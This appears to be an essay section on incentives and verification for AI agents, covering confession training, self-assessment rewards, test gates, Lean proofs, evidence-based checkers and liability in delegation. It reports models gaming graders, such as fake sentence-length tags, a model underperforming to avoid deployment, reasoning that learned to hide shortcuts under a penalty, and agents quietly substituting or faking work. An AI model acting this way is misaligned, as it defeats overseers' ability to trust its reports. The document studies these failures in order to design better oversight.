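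The competition results reflect the whole system, so they cannot show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed. In an experiment that bears more directly on this question, the model made 32 attempts at each of a set of olympiad-level problems and picked the one it had rated highest. DeepSeek's own checker scored those picks well above the model's average attempt, so the self-assessments separated better proofs from worse ones.

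### Work with less clear standards than proofs

The method depends on mathematicians mostly agreeing about what counts as a fault, and on a proof containing everything needed to find one. Parts of the warehouse report nearly meet these conditions. If a checker writes "the Leeds rent is monthly, not yearly", a meta-verifier with access to the listings can check this by opening one page. But if the checker objects that the recommendation gives too little weight to labour costs, two experts might disagree about whether that is a fault, and a meta-verifier trained on their ratings would learn their preferences.

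Dividing a loose standard into separate criteria can narrow the problem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies training with such criteria, using the scoring method of HealthBench, a test of medical answers. A checking model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward adds up the weighted verdicts. The study concludes that training tolerates a fair amount of error in the checker. However, the results were judged by a stronger model, which may also be wrong. If both models overlook the same fault, training could encourage it without lowering the measured score.

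For the warehouse report, this approach would suit criteria such as "every rent states its period". DeepSeek's method probably transfers best to claims that somebody can test once a checker has pointed them out, and much less well to the overall quality of a recommendation.

### Confessions

A worker usually knows whether it carried out a step, and this is much easier to report than the quality of its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such things. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

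A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and then confesses keeps any reward it got by cheating and also earns the reward for honesty. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that did not have those lengths, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

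OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it was 4.4%. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is measured across all runs, including those with no violation. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of runs, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

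The reward for confessions also comes from a judge model, which the confessing model could try to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they still expect honest confessions to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and admitting it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time.

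In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions in the sentence-length task. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of the violations.

Most of the missed violations happened when the model was confused about the instructions or did not realise it had made a mistake. So a worker that misread a monthly rent as a yearly one would confess nothing, but one that never reopened the listings could say so. Training also made the confessions look worse on one test. In that test, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the form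 asks about but never mention a problem that nobody thought to include.

The argument for honesty is also weaker for denials than for admissions. A judge can confirm an admission from one piece of evidence, but it has to check the whole answer to confirm "I followed every instruction." A model that became good at predicting which violations the judge would miss could learn to deny only those. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little compute for it.

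Confessions do not give an agent a reason to check. The warehouse worker can skip a $0.20 check, admit it and lose nothing. But confessions help the operator decide where to use its own checks. A further check is worth $0.32 to the user if the worker has already checked the figure, and $1.60 if the worker admits it has not.

### When a penalty teaches silence

An operator might want to go further and penalise the worker for each omission it admits. An accident at Google suggests what could follow. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model.

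Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's accompanying safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning made the training look successful. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the second measure suggests, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, though the evidence comes from a single small run.

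OpenAI's experiment and Google's accident fit the same explanation, though they are not a controlled comparison because they involved different models and different kinds of text. Not mentioning a shortcut is easier to learn than not taking it, so a penalty that also applies to the admission teaches the model to hide shortcuts before it teaches it to avoid them. OpenAI's design keeps the penalty separate from the admission.

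The operator can still fine a worker for admitting that it skipped a check, but the fine has to be lower than the expected cost of hiding the omission. Checking costs the warehouse worker a net $0.10. Suppose the operator uses its logs to discover 10% of concealed omissions and fines the worker $5 for each one it discovers, so that concealment costs $0.50 on average. If the fine for an admitted omission is $0.30, checking is the cheapest choice, and when the listings site is down and the worker cannot check, admitting this costs less than hiding it. With a $1 fine, the worker would hide it. If the operator has no independent way to discover concealed omissions, hiding one costs nothing, so any fine for admitting one would encourage concealment.

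The same applies when operators choose between agents instead of fining them. An operator that keeps whichever of two workers reports fewer skipped checks may be keeping the one that conceals more. It is safer to run the missing check when a worker admits skipping it, and to judge workers by the errors found in a random sample of their outputs.

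## Workflow rules that make skipping a check unprofitable

Bounties and confessions still let an agent finish without checking. An operator can prevent this with a rule that the agent earns no reward until something it does not control has tested its work.

In the warehouse job, an agent that skips the $0.20 check loses an average of $0.10 in reward, so it gains $0.10 overall. If the operator instead withholds the whole $5 reward whenever it discovers that the agent skipped a required check, skipping loses money as long as the operator discovers more than about 2% of skipped checks, because the agent risks $5 to gain $0.10.

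Retries weaken the rule. If a rejected agent can run the check, resubmit for $0.10 and still collect its $5, skipping is profitable unless the operator discovers at least half of the skipped checks. Retries also let bad work through by luck. If a test catches 80% of wrong outputs and each verdict is independent, an agent that submits the same wrong output up to ten times has an 89% chance of getting it accepted. An operator who uses a language model as the gate should therefore limit the number of attempts, because a model's verdict on the same output may vary, unlike a program's.

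### Writing the test before the work

Getting a wrong output through a gate is harder if someone other than the worker wrote the test in advance. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system built on this idea. A planner divides the task, specifies what each worker must return, and writes tests for every subtask before work begins. Some tests are short programs, and others are instructions for a model that checks the output. An output must pass all its tests. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

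The planner could require both a monthly and a yearly warehouse rent for each city and test that the yearly figure is twelve times the monthly one. A worker that entered the monthly rent in both columns would fail the test.

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the worker. The table compares VERIMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with two other teams, one with no checks and one with a general checker that judged each output against the worker's instructions.

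| Share of tasks solved | News questions | Basic coding | Hard coding | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Team without checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Team with a general checker | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VERIMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| VERIMAP without new plans | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |

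On the hard coding and olympiad problems, VERIMAP solved 12 percentage points more than the team with a general checker. New plans accounted for about 9 of those points on each. They added only 5 points to the other team's olympiad score and nothing to its hard coding score, probably because the general checker found so little to correct. It approved wrong programs on 71.6% of the hard coding tasks and never rejected a correct one. Its team solved the other 28.4%, so the checker must have approved essentially every program.

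VERIMAP approved wrong programs on 23.0% of the 74 hard coding problems and rejected correct ones on 21.6%. Its 4-point lead over a single strong agent there amounts to three problems. It approved wrong answers on 55.4% of the olympiad problems, nearly all of those it got wrong, and led the single agent by only 0.4 points.

The quality of the tests depends on the planner that writes them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions, while the team with a general checker answered 79.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4%. Most tests for these questions were written instructions, which are looser than programs.

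Xu and colleagues did not train any agents under these rules, so their results concern accuracy, not whether agents learn to stop skipping checks. The orchestrator's incentives also matter, because an orchestrator rewarded for the share of subtasks that pass could raise its score by writing easy tests.

### Proof checking and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic recounts that a prize of 100,000 gold marks, offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Entrants could submit a proof with little effort and leave others to find the flaw. Even serious work was slow to check. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians needed two months to find a critical gap.

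Anthropic's two computer-checked proofs of the theorem are the strongest case for gates. Dozens of agents wrote the first proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The later run, with 1,000 agents, took 28.7 hours, but the two times are not directly comparable because these agents started with 47 results proved in the first run. Martin reports that they used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. The grader checked their proofs of the theorem and 59 milestones.

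The agents wrote both proofs in Lean, which removes most of the incentive problem because an agent gains nothing by claiming a theorem it has not proved. For example, *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena project, reports that the argument in the first proof works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. A hurried human referee might overlook this gap, but Lean accepts the general theorem only when other proofs cover the smaller exponents. An earlier computer-checked result covers them.

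An agent may still skip its own test before submitting, but the grader rejects any faulty proof, so the user loses nothing. Later agents can build on an accepted theorem without rereading its proof. The verifier's dilemma does not arise, because a program runs the same check no matter how rare errors become.

Outsiders can also repeat the check. Buzzard compiled the first proof himself and reported that "it checks out". Compiling it on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's mathematics library, but no one had to read 13 million lines.

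Neither demonstration included a comparison team working without Lean. A gate also does not organise the work. In the first project, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs.

### Whether the agents proved the intended statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what readers think it means. An agent rewarded for accepted proofs could weaken the statement or define a term in a way that makes the theorem trivial. It could also add the conclusion as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof.

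In the first run, Anthropic guarded against this by checking with a program that the statement matched the one already in Lean's library. The proof also relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. In the second run, the researchers supplied the statements and the definitions they used. Fermat's theorem suits this approach because it takes one line to state and people had already written the formal statement.

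*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 agents translated a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean within a week. A change could enter the shared code only if everything still compiled and two reviewing agents approved it. One compared the Lean statements with the book, and the other judged code quality. All 340 target theorems and definitions eventually passed.

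The agents had to write many definitions themselves, and some early ones were placeholders, such as a function that returned its input unchanged in place of a complicated one. For one construction that takes the book five pages, agents wrote two different definitions, both wrong. Other agents proved the results that happened to follow from a wrong definition, and for the rest they left comments and counterexamples without repairing the definition. The accepted proofs were valid, but they were not about the book's construction.

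Gloeckle and colleagues checked key statements by hand and were confident in the result overall, but acknowledged that some theorems may still differ from the book. A program that tests the arithmetic in the warehouse cost table has the same weakness, since the sums can be right while the column labelled "yearly rent" contains monthly figures.

### A compiler with incomplete tests

Most software has tests instead of proofs, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

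Carlini asked for a compiler that depended on no other software. But one small part of Linux's start-up code for ordinary PCs must fit within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The finished compiler therefore uses GCC, an established compiler, for that part, which Carlini calls cheating. Linux still starts, so a start-up test would not reveal the substitution. Tests for correct output would also miss that the agents' compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off.

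Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added a stricter gate to stop new changes from breaking working code, but breakages were still a problem when he tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations. His main lesson was that the test must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise agents solve the wrong problem. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whereas with a set of tests, an agent can finish without doing the work in any case the tests miss.

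### Evidence instead of an agent's account

Where no complete test exists, an operator can require evidence with each claim of completion. The worker researching warehouse rents, for example, might have to link to every listing and quote the rent and the period it covers. A worker that never opened the listings would have to open them or invent the quotations, so skipping the check saves less effort. The requirement fails if nobody opens the links, because invented evidence then earns the same reward as real evidence.

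*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a checker that does not rely on the agent's account. One model searches the final files and data and the record of the agent's actions, then proposes claims with the exact location of the evidence. A separate step retrieves that evidence and tests each claim against it. This step compares exact values mechanically and sends other claims to a model that is given only the claim and the cited source. Sauron accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it.

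In one example, an agent reported that it had updated a spending report. Sauron found that the saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, while the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one containing an inserted failure. They compared it with existing checkers, including Gandalf, which normally inspects the final files and data, and Autorubric, which normally reads only the agent's response.

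| Checker | Failures caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full action record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full action record | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, normal version | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric, normal version | 51% | 68% |

At the warehouse error rate of 5%, about 72% of Sauron's flags would be right, compared with 30% for the checker in the earlier example. Each check cost about $0.21, almost the same as a warehouse check.

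Access to the action record helped the other checkers, but they did not always compare it with the final data. In some runs, an agent tried to save a change but the data stayed the same. Even with the full record, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones, while Sauron told the two apart every time.

In a separate experiment, Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed failures and false alarms. Removing the action record lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the step that tests claims lowered it only to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%, so most of the benefit came from the action record.

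The researchers inserted the failures themselves, and all these runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did not test Sauron against agents trained to fool it, and they warn that text an agent leaves in its files could mislead the checking models. Sauron could detect that a warehouse worker never opened a listing, but it would pass an accurate copy of a listing that was itself wrong.

### Separate checkers and separate budgets

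A worker that approves its own output gets its reward whether or not it checked for errors. Having another agent approve the output prevents this. In an experiment by Anthropic, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter decided which findings were valid and new, so an agent could not raise the count by submitting duplicates. One team found 266 flaws, but Anthropic did not report how many invalid findings the arbiter rejected.

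A separate checker achieves little if its reward depends on the same completed job. Suppose the warehouse checker receives $1 whenever the grader accepts a report. Catching errors in the rents earns it an average of $0.02, while rejecting the work could cost it the full $1. A fixed payment removes the incentive to approve but gives the checker no reason to examine the work, so the operator still needs to test it with planted errors or random re-checks.

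A shared token budget also discourages checking, because each check leaves fewer tokens for finishing the report. The operator could set aside $1 per report for the five checks and take back whatever is left. The agent would then have a reason to check, provided the budget also covers repairs.

Agents can also spend too much time checking. Carlini found that Claude, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He therefore gave his test program a fast setting that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got a different sample of tests, which stayed the same from run to run so the agent could tell whether it had broken something.

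The operator must also decide what happens when the budget runs out. In Sauron, any requirement still undecided at that point counts as unmet. If it counted as met, a worker could gain by making its output long and hard to check.

### Responsibility along a chain of delegation

When five workers share the loss from a rejected report equally, a check is worth only $0.02 to the worker that runs it. If a record traces the error to one worker, that worker can be charged the whole $5 loss, which restores the check's value to $0.10. If the responsible worker instead had to cover the user's $40 loss, checking would be profitable as long as the record traced more than one error in eight to its source.

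*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to chains in which agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C. B must verify C's work and pass signed evidence of the check to A with its own result. A then checks B's work and whether B properly checked C's. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B liable and B seeks compensation from C. Because B cannot escape liability by blaming C, it has a reason to check C's work before using it.

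They also propose withholding payment until the work passes verification and requiring a deposit from the worker. For long chains, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept liability for all the work done below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. In the warehouse job, the orchestrator could be the agent that makes this choice for the whole report.

This is a framework without experiments, and it depends on the quality of the signed evidence. A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the signer opened the listings. Liability also works only if the agent has something to lose, and Anthropic notes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose". The penalty must therefore affect the model's training, the operator's choice of agents, or a person or company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) takes the last approach by using signed credentials to link an agent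 to an accountable human owner. In its example, the owner Alice authorises her agent to trade up to $50,000 for a limited time. If Alice must pay for its mistakes, she has a reason to require checks.

Some errors can't be traced to a single step. When the agents' compiler failed to build Linux, Carlini compiled most files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then narrowed down which files caused the failure. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Similarly, one warehouse worker could correctly report monthly rents while another correctly followed an instruction to treat its inputs as yearly. The fault would be in the handoff, so it would be wrong to blame either worker.

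Agents can also put effort into the record instead of the work. When Gloeckle and colleagues required agents to document what was blocking them, some became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats" and explained at length why a distant problem prevented progress. Clear ownership may help, and when an agent reports nearby problems without fixing them, Anthropic advises developers to say who owns the code.

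### Delay, gaming and open-ended work

Gates can slow work badly. In the textbook project, changes waited in a single queue, and by the time one reached the front it was often incompatible with newer code. Agents revised their changes repeatedly, then gave up and filed new issues, which started more agents and lengthened the queue.

Much of this delay came from the queue's design. Gloeckle and colleagues point to an existing remedy, which is to test several changes together and separate them only if the group fails. The two kinds of reviewer made up 45% of the agents but used only about 6% of the tokens, not counting the revisions they requested.

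Operators can also require checks only for work that justifies them. Tomašev and colleagues would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the full procedure. They would make certain checks mandatory for tasks such as financial transactions, because agents competing on price or speed could otherwise win work by skipping those checks.

Any gate makes its test a target for cheating, but it can also make cheating much harder, as Thaman's hardened environments did without reducing completed tasks much. Operators can improve a test when they find a gap, as Carlini did throughout his project. This is harder during training, because a model may try thousands of shortcuts before anyone notices that one works. An operator that trains agents against a gate therefore needs a separate test that never affects the reward.

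Open-ended work is harder to cover with tests. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until every part has a precise test, and only then delegating the parts. That would work for the warehouse rents and shipping rates, but a report could pass the test for every part and still give bad advice.

On 2,586 requirements for personal-assistant tasks, Sauron disagreed with human graders 65 times. All but three disagreements were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed, which suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in interpretation. For the warehouse recommendation, an operator could use gates to check the facts and calculations and leave the final judgement to a person.
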